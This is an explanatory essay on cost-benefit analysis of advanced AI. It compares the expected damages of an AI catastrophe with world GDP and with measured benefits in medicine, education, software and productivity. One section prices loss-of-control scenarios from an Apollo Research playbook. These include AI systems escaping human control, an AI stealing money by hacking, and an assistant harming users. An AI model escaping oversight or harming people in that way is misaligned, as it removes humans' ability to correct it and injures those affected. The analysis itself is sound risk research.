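# Weighing the expected damages of an AI catastrophe against world GDP and the future benefits of AI

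## What is being compared when AI's risks are set against its benefits?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could bring large gains in income, science and medicine. Many of the people who build it also warn that it could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Economists, philosophers and lawyers have tried to weigh these prospects with cost-benefit analysis, the method governments use to judge road-safety rules and pollution limits. Some argue that the possible damage is so large compared with world output that the risk should be decisive. Others reply that the benefits, above all longer lives, justify a substantial risk. They disagree partly about facts, such as how likely a catastrophe is, and partly about what to count as a loss, over how many years, and compared with what.

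The argument mostly concerns systems more capable than today's. Transformative AI could do every economically valuable task better than people and so automate human labour. Superintelligence would far exceed the best human ability in nearly every field. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser term. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses it for a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The worst outcome under discussion is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an irreversible loss of most of humanity's future prospects.

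### The break-even risk

Expected damage is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by the size of the loss if it happens. A 10% chance of losing $50 billion carries an expected damage of $5 billion. Whether that is worth risking depends on what one stands to gain. Let D be the loss in a catastrophe, B the gain if all goes well, and p the probability of catastrophe. Going ahead pays only if

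(1 − p)B > pD

which rearranges to

p < B / (B + D).

The right-hand side is the break-even risk, the highest probability of catastrophe at which going ahead is still worth it.

Suppose that a world without advanced AI is worth 900 units, a world in which AI goes well is worth 1,000, and an extinct world is worth nothing. Then the benefit B is 100, the damage D is 900, and the break-even risk is 10%. At a 5% risk, the expected gain is 95 units and the expected damage is 45, so the gamble is worth taking. At a 20% risk, it is not worth taking, because the expected gain falls to 80 and the expected damage rises to 180. Only the ratio of D to B matters, so the result is the same in dollars, years of life or any other unit, provided B and D are both measured in it.

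World GDP does not appear in this inequality. An expected damage many times larger than world output means that the stakes are high, but it is not a reason to reject a project whose expected gain is even larger. GDP matters to the decision only if the benefits of AI are mainly extra income, because then B depends partly on the size of the economy.

The inequality is also crude because it allows only two outcomes, complete success and catastrophe, and leaves out partial successes and smaller disasters. It also treats a 10% chance of losing everything as equal to a certain loss of 10%, which many people would dispute when the loss is irreversible.

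### The baseline

B and D are both measured from a baseline, which is what would happen without the AI in question, so changing the baseline changes both. If ordinary progress would raise the baseline from 900 units to 950, AI adds only 50 and a catastrophe destroys 950, so the break-even risk falls from 10% to 5%. If wars, pandemics and other dangers would instead lower the baseline to 800, the gain grows to 200, the loss shrinks to 800, and the break-even risk rises from 10% to 20%.

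In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) uses the darker baseline, arguing that forgoing superintelligence isn't safe because about 170,000 people already die every day. The average person alive has roughly 40 years left. If AI-led medicine held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, remaining life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. The average person would therefore gain 1,360 years if a launch went well and lose 40 if it killed everyone, so the break-even risk is 1,360/1,400, or 97%. Above that risk, a launch would lower the average life expectancy of people now alive. The calculation leaves out future generations and how people feel about gambling with their lives.

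*The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) weighs faster economic growth from AI against a risk of extinction. Houlden (2024) extended this analysis with a more optimistic baseline, in which the economy also grows without AI, and found that the case for accepting a high risk weakened.

### Putting lives and money in one unit

Bostrom measures risks and benefits in years of life, but most economists measure them in dollars, so they need a dollar value for the risk of death. They use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of that reduction. For example, if each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death.

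Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that researchers estimate the value of a statistical life either by asking people or by observing their behavior, such as what they pay for smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, or the extra wages employers pay for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main estimate for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

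The figure of $10 million per life is based on how people trade money against small risks of death, and it doesn't scale to large ones. It implies that avoiding a 10% chance of death is worth $1 million, which most people could not raise, and almost nobody would accept certain death for $10 million. Using the figure for human extinction therefore applies it far outside the range of risks it was derived from.

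Monetary gains also need adjusting, because an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. One common assumption is that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so going from $50,000 a year to $100,000 helps as much as going from $100,000 to $200,000. A tenfold rise is then worth a little over three doublings. If the value of extra consumption falls faster than this, even unlimited wealth may add only a finite amount of wellbeing. This limit applies much less to extra years of life, because each year gives people more time to enjoy what they have. B therefore depends heavily on whether AI mainly makes people richer or helps them live longer.

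### Yearly flows and lifetime stocks

World GDP is the market value of what the world produces in one year, about $111 trillion in 2025. It is a flow, like a salary, while wealth and remaining years of life are stocks. The loss from extinction is also a stock, because it includes the loss of every later year. Comparisons that mix flows and stocks can be badly misleading.

A hypothetical catastrophe with a 10% chance of destroying $1,000 trillion of value has an expected damage of $100 trillion, nearly a full year of world output. But the world produces output every year, so the fair comparison is with the net present value of that output, which is the sum of all future years with later years marked down more. The yearly markdown is the discount rate. At 5%, a level income that never ends is worth twenty times one year's payment. World output of $111 trillion a year is then worth $2,220 trillion,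 even without growth, and the expected damage is less than 5% of that.

The same conversion can make benefits look enormous. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who considered what it would be worth if AGI raised living standards everywhere to a respectable level for a rich country. That would take a tenfold increase in world GDP, and Russell valued the income at $13,500 trillion, using a 5% discount rate. By the twenty-times rule, this corresponds to about $675 trillion a year. At a 2.5% discount rate, the same income would be worth $27,000 trillion. Neither total can sensibly be compared with one year's losses.

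Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, converts the value of avoiding a risk of death into a share of annual income. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). The sum can exceed a year's GDP per person because it protects all of a person's remaining life, perhaps 40 years. If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, people can spread the payment over that time, at roughly 5–10% of income a year.

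Discounting matters most when gains and losses fall at different dates. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as a nuclear war, pandemic or AI disaster that kills at least five billion people, and they consider a set of measures that would cut the chance of one within a decade by 0.1 percentage points. They calculate that this would save 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at a cautious $7 million each. If the whole benefit arrives only at the end of the decade, a 7% discount rate reduces it to $646 billion, and a 3% rate reduces it to about $945 billion.

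Discounting has a far stronger effect over centuries. At a 3% rate, with a constant yearly chance of death in each case, Bostrom's life expectancies of 1,400 and 40 years shrink to the equivalent of about 33 and 18 years. The break-even risk drops from 97% to roughly 44%, because most of the extra life is so far in the future that it hardly counts, while the risk of dying at launch is immediate.

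### Whether to build, when to build, and what to spend on safety

Three decisions tend to run together in this debate, and they need different sums.

Jones (2024) considers whether to build a risky AI at all, and looks for the conditions under which rapid progress should continue or stop. The alternative here is never building it, so all of B is at stake and the break-even formula applies unchanged.

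Deciding when to build AI means comparing a launch now with a launch later. Most of the benefit arrives either way, so the comparison is between the deaths and lost income caused by the delay and any reduction in risk from the extra time. In the earlier invented world, where the break-even risk is 10%, building at an actual risk of 5% is better than never building. But if another year of safety research would lower the risk to 4%, waiting would save one percentage point of a 1,000-unit future, or 10 units. If the year's delay loses only 4 units, it is better to wait.

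Bostrom compares the decision whether to delay launching AI to that of a heart patient who could postpone a dangerous operation in the hope of a better surgeon, but might die of the disease while waiting. In his model, the best delay is usually less than ten years. Very fast and very slow progress on safety both favour an earlier launch, because fast progress soon makes the risk low, while slow progress means that waiting reduces it only slightly.

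A third question is how much to spend on safety. Jones addresses it in the 2025 paper, assuming that somebody will develop AI regardless, so the only benefit he counts from the spending is a lower chance of catastrophe. In most of the scenarios he considers, that benefit justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even when he gives no weight to future generations.

Larger expected benefits from AI raise the level of risk worth accepting when deciding whether to build it, but they also justify spending more on safety because they make survival more valuable. Someone can therefore consistently hold that AI is worth building at a 5% risk of catastrophe and that governments spend far too little on reducing that risk.

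### Who holds what

Shah and colleagues, writing for a company that builds AI systems, judge that AGI's benefits outweigh its dangers, so long as developers take proper precautions. They accept that never building it would prevent the harm, but note that this would also give up the benefits. Their judgment depends heavily on the precautions. They describe their own safety plan as a research agenda with many open problems, and their statement does not cover what should happen if those problems remain unsolved.

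In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call, by Bostrom's account, for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. They regard catastrophe as almost certain. If its probability were 99%, for example, the benefits of success would have to be more than 99 times the damages of catastrophe to outweigh the risk. Yet Bostrom reads them as favouring superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, in which case their ban is partly about timing. He himself thinks people alive today should often accept even a high probability of catastrophe. For many settings of his model, he recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

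In *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), the legal scholar John McGinnis sees an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk at present. He argues that the benefits of continued progress are certain, while experts do not agree that the danger exists. He also argues that regulators could not tell which lines of research are dangerous, national rules might give rogue states an advantage, and nobody could verify an international ban. He would rather subsidise the development of safe AI, which puts him closer to Jones on spending than his title suggests. His premise that the risks are not imminent has since weakened. In 2025, the Google DeepMind team found it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030.

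*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) uses international law to answer McGinnis. It appeals to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing action against serious or irreversible harm. It also cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of that principle who makes an exception for catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. In such cases, Sunstein would have regulators look for the cheapest way to reduce the danger, without first showing that the benefits of acting exceed the costs.

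That avoids the need for a value of p, but B still has to be considered. McGinnis had asked why the innovations that regulation prevents should count for less than the harms it averts, and his objection is strong if AI can save many lives. About 170,000 people die each day, so a year's delay to a technology that would have prevented a tenth of those deaths would mean about six million more deaths.

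## How large are the damages of an AI catastrophe in dollars, and beside world GDP?

Few people have estimated the economic cost of specific AI disasters. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, did so in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, which deals with AI systems that escape human control. They used economic cost to compare very different events because it tends to rise with both the number of people harmed and the time it takes to stop the harm.

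The team searched 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies for detailed explanations of how an AI system could cause some outcome. Forty of these scenarios fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough to price, either because someone had already estimated the cost of a similar event or because the team could make a rough estimate itself.

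| Scenario | Pricing method | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | Average of total world wealth and a 2004 estimate by Richard Posner | $543.5 trillion |
| Pandemic on the scale of the Black Death | 25–35% of humanity dies, at $50,000 a life | $120 trillion |
| Decades of economic dislocation | A 15% fall in world output, as in the Great Depression | $16.7 trillion |
| Simultaneous bioweapon attacks | Economic cost of Covid-19 | $14.4 trillion |
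| Security software paralyses US infrastructure | Damage from two hurricanes, scaled up to the whole country | $13.3 trillion |
| AI-driven clash between the US and China | Trade losses from a conflict over Taiwan | $5.5 trillion |
| Blackouts in the US and EU | 5–15% of electricity demand unmet for three months | $2.3 trillion |
| Email assistant that makes users anxious | Extra US medical costs, per year | $6.3 billion |
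| AI system steals money by hacking | A cautious reading of "billions of dollars" | $3 billion |

The report's text gives a range of $30 billion to $550 trillion, though the two smallest entries in its table fall below that.

### Disasters short of extinction

Most of these totals depend on the choice of historical analogy. To estimate the damage from paralysed infrastructure, Stix and colleagues used Hurricane Maria, which did damage worth 87% of Puerto Rico's GDP in 2017. The same share of US GDP is $25.4 trillion. Scaling up Hurricane Sandy's damage to New York and New Jersey in the same way gives only $1.28 trillion. The published figure of $13.3 trillion is the midpoint of these two numbers, which differ twentyfold, so it is only a guess at the order of magnitude.

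For the economic collapse, the team applied the fall in world output between 1929 and 1932, about 15%, to a world GDP of $111.3 trillion, which gives a loss of about $16.7 trillion. They rightly call this extremely conservative, since it counts one year's loss and the scenario describes decades of dislocation. If output stayed 15% lower for 20 years, the loss would total $334 trillion before discounting.

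The blackout estimate is better supported. A 5–15% electricity shortfall over three months would leave users without 82 to 246 million megawatt-hours, and earlier research on long outages puts the loss at $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour. Multiplying the low figures gives $0.8 trillion, and multiplying the high figures gives $3.7 trillion. The war estimate is midway between forecasts of a 1% and a 10% loss of world output, and it excludes the cost of the fighting.

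Pandemics are the best-documented case, but the $14.4 trillion figure for Covid-19 leaves out the value of the lives lost. It averages two estimates of the cost to the world economy, $13.8 trillion and $15 trillion. Jones puts the American death toll at 1.3 million, which at $10 million a life comes to $13 trillion, nearly as much as the economic loss for the whole world. Many of the victims were old, so counting years of life lost would give a lower figure, but deaths would still be a large part of the total. Jones and two co-authors had earlier calculated, using a death rate of 0.44%, that Americans would have given up 28% of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic, whereas the fall in economic activity cost them nearly 4%.

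By contrast, the $120 trillion for the Black Death scenario counts deaths but not lost output, so the table's two pandemic figures measure different things.

The 12 prices can't be used to estimate what a typical AI disaster would cost, because Stix and colleagues assign no probabilities and 28 of their 40 scenarios were too vague to price. They also acknowledge that extinction may be over-represented because its outcome is clear-cut. It would also be wrong to add the prices together. Martin and Pindyck (2014), in *Averting Catastrophes*, ask how governments should judge policies against catastrophes, and a research summary from the American Economic Association explains why it is wrong to consider them one at a time. Removing one danger makes the world safer, which reduces what people will pay to remove the next. For instance, defending the planet against asteroids is worth somewhat less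 once climate change is no longer a threat.

### Posner's $600 trillion

Apollo prices extinction by averaging two numbers. The first is the world's total personal wealth, which the Swiss bank UBS estimates at $487 trillion. The second is $600 trillion, from *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, a 2004 book by Richard Posner, a US federal judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law.

*The Big One* (Parson, 2007), a review of the book, describes Posner's calculation. He took the 6 billion people then alive, doubled the number to allow for future lives, and valued each life at $50,000. Posner accepted the usual value of several million dollars per life for ordinary risks, but cut it about a hundredfold for dangers with a probability below one in a million, such as a 10-kilometre asteroid impact.

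Posner gave three reasons for the cut, and Parson rejects them all. The first was that studies of people's real choices do not cover such tiny risks, but Parson answers that a lack of data is no evidence for a lower value. The second was that people ignore remote dangers, but Parson notes that they tend to overestimate the ones they dread or cannot control. The third was that the amount people will pay to avoid a risk stops rising in proportion to the risk once it becomes large, and that something similar might happen with very small risks. Parson replies that standard models predict this effect for large risks but imply a constant value per unit of risk below roughly 1 in 1,000.

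Because of this cut, Posner put a higher price on some smaller catastrophes than on human extinction. A two-kilometre asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people has an annual probability of about 1 in 250,000, which is above his threshold, so he valued each life at $2 million and the total damage at $3,000 trillion. That is five times his figure for extinction, although the asteroid would kill only a quarter of humanity. In a talk reported by Reason, he priced a bioterrorist attack that killed 100 million Americans at $1,000 trillion, also more than extinction, by counting $7 million for each life and $300 trillion for pain and suffering.

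The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2005) explains in another review that Posner presented $600 trillion as a minimum, to show that precautions were worth taking even if lives counted for very little. A deliberately low figure works well in that argument but badly as an estimate of the actual loss, which is how Apollo uses it. The figure also fails Posner's own test when applied to AI, because the median AI researcher in the survey that Jones cites puts the risk at 5% or 10%, at least 50,000 times Posner's threshold.

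### Three prices for extinction

Replacing Posner's figure with the value of a statistical life that US agencies use greatly changes the total. The simplest version applies the American value of $10 million to each of the world's 8.2 billion people. Another version scales that value to income. Ten million dollars is about 118 times US GDP per person, and applying the same multiple to world GDP per person gives total damages of about 118 years of world GDP.

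| Method | Sum | Cost of extinction | Expected damage of a 1% risk | Risk at which expected damage equals one year's world GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's average | ($487 trillion + $600 trillion) ÷ 2 | $543.5 trillion | $5.4 trillion, or 5% of a year's GDP | About 20% |
| US value for everyone | 8.2 billion × $10 million | $82,000 trillion | $820 trillion, or 7.4 years' GDP | 0.14% |
| US value scaled to income | 118 × $111 trillion | About $13,100 trillion | $131 trillion, or 1.2 years' GDP | 0.85% |

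The highest price is 150 times the lowest. At a 5% risk of extinction, the expected damage is a quarter of a year's world GDP using Apollo's figure, about six years' GDP using the income-scaled figure, and 37 years' using the flat figure. Whether the expected damage exceeds a year's world GDP therefore depends on the price put on human life as well as on the probability of extinction.

The income-scaled price is the best of the three for this purpose. World GDP per person is about $13,500, so $10 million is around 740 years of the average person's income. People on that income don't pay American rates for safety, because they need the money for food, housing and schooling. Scaling the value down to their income gives about $1.6 million a person. This figure reflects how much of their own income people would give up for safety, and doesn't mean that poorer people's lives matter less. It is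 close to the global average of around $1.5 million that Wiener suggests, which would come to $12,300 trillion for 8.2 billion people.

Using a flat price counts every life equally, which is attractive, but it doesn't extend that idea to money. If a poor person's life counts the same as a rich person's, then a dollar taken from the poor person should count for more, and it no longer makes sense to compare the total with unweighted world GDP.

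Income scaling also makes the comparison steadier from year to year. Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, a chart based on International Monetary Fund forecasts, puts world GDP at $123.6 trillion. Using that figure lowers the damages of extinction from 739 years of GDP to 663 under the flat method, but leaves them at 118 years under the income-scaled method, because the value of each life rises with income.

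A person with 40 years left could value them at 118 years of income because people want to be alive for reasons other than what they produce. At today's GDP per person, an average American would account for about $3.4 million of output over those 40 years. An estimate based only on lost output leaves out the remaining $6.6 million, which is most of the total.

None of the sums except Posner's includes people who have not yet been born. Counting them could raise the price much further.

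### From small risks to certain death

Multiplying a figure based on small risks by the whole population needs some justification, and a simple model indicates how far the multiplication can go. Suppose that a person values each remaining year of life at three years' consumption, which is roughly 118 years of income spread over 40 years. Suppose too that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The largest share of all future consumption that this person would give up to remove an immediate risk of death p is then

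1 − e^(−3p).

Simple multiplication would give 3p instead. At a 1% risk, the two answers are almost identical, at 2.96% and 3% of future consumption. At 10%, the person would give up 26%, while multiplication gives 30%. At 50%, the answers are 78% and an impossible 150%. To avoid certain death, the person would give up 95%, while multiplication gives 300%.

So $131 trillion is a reasonable price for a 1% risk of extinction. The figure of $13,100 trillion for certain extinction is best read as shorthand for the rate at which people trade money against small risks, since humanity could not pay that much. Expected damage reaches one year's GDP at a risk of 0.85%, well within the range where that rate applies.

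Estimated damages are higher if we ask what people would accept in compensation instead of what they would pay. At $10 million a life, a one-in-six chance of death is worth about $1.7 million. But Posner thought most people would want far more than that to play a round of Russian roulette, perhaps many billions of dollars, The Harvard Crimson reports. People's wealth limits what they can pay but not what they can demand. Compensation is arguably the better measure for a large risk that a few companies or governments impose on everyone else, since the people exposed have not agreed to the risk. If so, multiplying the value of a life by the chance of death would understate the damage.

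### A loss larger than all the world's wealth

The income-scaled price is 27 times the world's total wealth. It can exceed total wealth because wealth counts only what people can own and sell, which leaves out the value of their lives. UBS's wealth estimate covers financial and non-financial assets, mainly property, according to eNCA's *World sees record millionaire growth as wealth climbs in 2025*.

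Using wealth to price extinction therefore gives odd results. According to UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026*, personal wealth grew by 10.8% in 2025, helped by strong financial markets and a weaker dollar. From a starting figure of $487 trillion, that growth would add more than $50 trillion to the cost of human extinction, although hardly anything about human life had changed. By the same reasoning, a market crash that halved all asset prices would be half as bad as human extinction.

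Personal wealth understates even the lost income. If world output stayed constant, its present value at a 5% discount rate would be $2,220 trillion, more than four times all personal wealth. Much of that output goes to workers as wages, and wealth excludes future wages because nobody can buy or sell another person's.

Some critics object to any price. A writer in Mises Daily, a libertarian publication, took Posner's $600 trillion as unintended proof that the economic analysis of law had become absurd. Wiener argues that such sums leave out the special loss when all of humanity disappears, and he borrows the economist Michael Toman's phrase "serious underestimate of infinity".

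An infinite price, however, would not help anyone decide which danger to tackle first. Every danger with any chance of ending humanity would have the same infinite expected damage, whether the chance was one in ten or one in a trillion. A rough finite price can at least settle the easy cases. Posner found that about $4 million a year was spent on asteroid defence. If the loss would be $3,000 trillion, that level of spending makes sense only when the annual chance of a two-kilometre strike is about 1 in 800 million, and the real chance is some 3,000 times higher. Parson points out that the comparison doesn't establish whether extra spending would reduce the risk. But that question would be worth investigating even if the price were a hundred times too high.

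### World GDP as a yardstick

Comparing the damages with world GDP gives a sense of their scale, but GDP is a poor measure of the harm from deaths. The World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World* series defines GDP as the value added by all producers, adjusted for product taxes and subsidies, with no deduction for worn-out equipment or depleted resources. An epidemic that killed only retired people could leave GDP almost unchanged, and rebuilding after an earthquake adds to it.

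A loss greater than a year's world GDP is also less exceptional than it sounds. About 62 million people die every year. At the income-scaled value of $1.6 million each, these deaths amount to a loss of about $99 trillion, or nearly 90% of world GDP. That overstates the loss, since most people who die are old and the $1.6 million is an average for people with decades left. Still, if losses of this size were enough to justify a decision by themselves, they would also justify almost any project that promised to greatly reduce ordinary mortality, including risky ones.

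Dollar totals also don't show whether humanity can recover from a loss. On Apollo's figures, extinction costs about as much as 33 Great Depressions, but humanity could survive that many depressions. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister and economist Andrew Leigh, accounts for this by multiplying the wellbeing of each future year by a survival term, which equals one while humanity exists and zero after it has died out. Extinction therefore reduces the value of every later year to zero, whereas a depression lowers consumption for a time.

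In one of Posner's examples, the decision to build depended on the probability of disaster, the value of a life and the worth of the research, and world GDP played no part in the calculation. He examined a particle collider in New York State that a few scientists feared might set off a chain reaction and destroy the Earth. He valued its research at $250 million a year, which left a net benefit of $400 million after costs. Using $600 trillion for the loss of the Earth and an annual probability of 1 in 10 million, he put the expected damage over ten years at $500 million. That is less than a thousandth of 1% of today's world GDP, yet it was enough to turn the net benefit into a loss of $100 million. With a risk estimate of 1 in 500 million a year, from the European laboratory CERN, the expected damage fell to $10 million and the collider was worth building. Replacing his $50,000 value for a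 life with a conventional one would raise that damage by 40 to 100 times, to between $400 million and $1 billion, and wipe out the benefit again.

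## What are AI's benefits in health, education and industry worth so far?

Posner could sum up the collider's benefits in one figure, $250 million of research a year. AI's benefits are spread across hospitals, schools, offices and homes, and researchers have measured only parts of them. Most results are in units such as cancers found or programs released, which economists still have to convert to dollars.

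### Breast-cancer screening

One of the cleanest tests of AI's benefits comes from breast cancer screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

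Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, 1.5% of women without cancer got a false alarm.

Finding more cancers doesn't always improve health, because some tumours would never have done any harm. The improvement was in invasive cancers, not in those still confined to where they began, which is somewhat reassuring. The number of interval cancers is a better guide. These are cancers that screening misses and that are found before the next round or within two years of the last one. Women screened with AI had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76 for those screened without it. This 12% fall was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse than standard screening. It did show this, and AI also reduced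 the radiologists' workload.

Economists usually value a health gain by the years of life it adds. If a life with 40 years left is worth $10 million, each year is worth $250,000. If each interval cancer avoided also saves two years of life, the 12% fall in these cancers is worth about $105 per woman screened. The two years are purely an assumption, because the trial's published results do not cover deaths. The plausible range for the change in interval cancers gives anything from a loss of about $160 to a gain of about $310 per woman. So even a trial of this size can't establish whether the effect on survival is worth anything, and the surest benefit so far is the time saved for radiologists.

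### Learning with AI and without it

The evidence on education is thinner. A November 2026 Stanford University review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues found only 52 papers with strong causal evidence in a collection of 1,686. Most of the newer ones studied university students, and many concerned science or computing.

AI's effect on learning seems to depend heavily on how students use it. In one study, American students who mainly had AI draft their essays produced better ones, but the advantage disappeared when they later wrote without help. Brazilian undergraduates finished a presentation faster with AI and then did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. Results are better when students ask AI to explain new material. Some of these students scored higher on later tests taken without AI, and in two American studies the gains were still there three days to a week later. Other studies found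 AI tutors no better than ordinary materials.

Nobody can yet put a credible dollar value on what AI has done for learning. Economists commonly price education by what it adds to later earnings, but Walker and colleagues found no evidence yet on whether any learning gains from AI last. Faster drafting is a benefit in an office, where the document is the product, but students write essays to learn, and having AI write them can destroy the value of the exercise. AI does save teachers time in planning lessons, although one new study found that giving teachers an AI support tool lowered their students' motivation and confidence.

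### Software and science

Software developers adopted AI early, and their work leaves detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had ordered them to double their output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally checks. Output per developer roughly doubled after ten months, and the share of changes later reversed did not rise.

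AI may not have caused all of the increase, because developers chose when to start using it and how much. When the team compared each developer with their earlier record and allowed for company-wide trends, output rose about 1.5-fold. The gains were mostly in newer code, with very little in old code. Meanwhile, the number of changes each reviewer had to check doubled, and reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. The team considers the company an unusually favourable case because it paid for unlimited use of the tools.

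More code does not necessarily mean more useful software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, with similar developers from a year earlier. Those who used every generation of AI tools, up to agents that work unsupervised, recorded 180% more code changes but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. In four large app stores, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

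Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to bottlenecks. People still have to review code, decide what to release and find users, and AI's output is a poor substitute for that work. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, which the team estimates at 0.25, a very low value. Suppose that AI-written code and human checking start out equally important, with this elasticity between them. Output Y then depends on code C and checking H, each starting at 1, as follows:

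Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If C rises to 2.8 while H stays at 1, output rises by 24%. If C becomes infinite, output still rises by only 26%.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research, but they also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and said they spent a lot of time checking AI's output. The savings are self-reported, and the study came mainly from Google, which sells AI. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, found that 98% of the scientists surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Those scientists had chosen to use ChatGPT, and their forecast does not measure actual discoveries.

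### From faster tasks to GDP

Many economists use Hulten's theorem to estimate how much savings on particular tasks raise productivity across the whole economy. The theorem implies that the increase is roughly the affected tasks' share of GDP multiplied by the average cost saving on them. Productivity here means total factor productivity, or how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment.

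The best-known low forecast comes from the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to meaningfully affect only about 4.6% of US tasks within a decade (Fortune, 2024). According to *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, a review of the evidence, his model gives a productivity gain of less than 0.66% over the ten years. Together, these figures imply an average saving of about 14% on the affected tasks. The rise in GDP would be closer to 1%, according to MIT Sloan, which contrasts this with the consulting firm McKinsey's estimate of $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year.

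The result of Acemoglu's formula depends almost entirely on the inputs. If AI affected tasks making up 30% of GDP and cut their cost by 30%, the formula would give a gain of 9%. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* notes that the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used it in the same year as Acemoglu and reached a very different answer.

Later forecasts vary even more. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) is among the more cautious. At the other extreme, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, includes a scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI's abilities are growing extremely fast but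 expect the economy to respond slowly.

| Forecast | Date | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024 | US productivity up by less than 0.66% and GDP by about 1% in ten years |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | September 2025 | US GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest scenario | September 2026 | Less than half a percentage point added to US growth by 2030 |
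| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | September 2026 | US growth of 15% a year by 2030 |
| Moll and Imas | September 2026 | Growth of perhaps 4–5% a year in advanced economies over the next 10–15 years |

US productivity has since picked up. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.4% higher than a year earlier. It has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle, but that is close to the average of 2.2% since 1947.

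Economists disagree about how much AI has contributed to US productivity growth. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford estimates that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its ten-year average, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. He explains this by arguing that major technologies raise productivity only after firms have spent years reorganising around them. The evidence for AI's role is indirect. The government cut its estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 while output kept growing, which means that output per worker rose but does not show why. The economist Torsten Slok saw no sign of AI in the figures for US employment, productivity or inflation, according to Fortune (2026).

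Others have moved towards Brynjolfsson's view. Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (March 2026) that the national data had begun to show gains from AI, and that the economist Jason Furman now agreed. But a few months later, four Federal Reserve economists concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) that AI's effect on national productivity still appeared small. They think the recent improvement probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

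Acemoglu has hardly changed his estimate of AI's effect on productivity. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, June 2026) puts it at a gain of roughly 0.55% over the next decade. National statistics could not confirm such a small effect. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised third-quarter productivity growth from an annual rate of 3.6% to 4.9%, measured output per hour rose by about 0.3%, more than half the total gain Acemoglu expects in ten years.

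Acemoglu's assumptions are easier to check. In the 2024 article he dismissed language models' ability to write Shakespearean sonnets as a "gimmick". *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimated that AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the United States, but that this had raised developers' output by only 3.6%. Acemoglu's assumption that AI would affect 4.6% of tasks now looks too low, but the findings on software support his broader argument that large savings on some tasks can add little to total output.

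### The value of free services

GDP counts what people pay, and most people pay little or nothing for AI chatbots. It leaves out consumer surplus, which is the difference between the most users would pay for something and what they actually pay.

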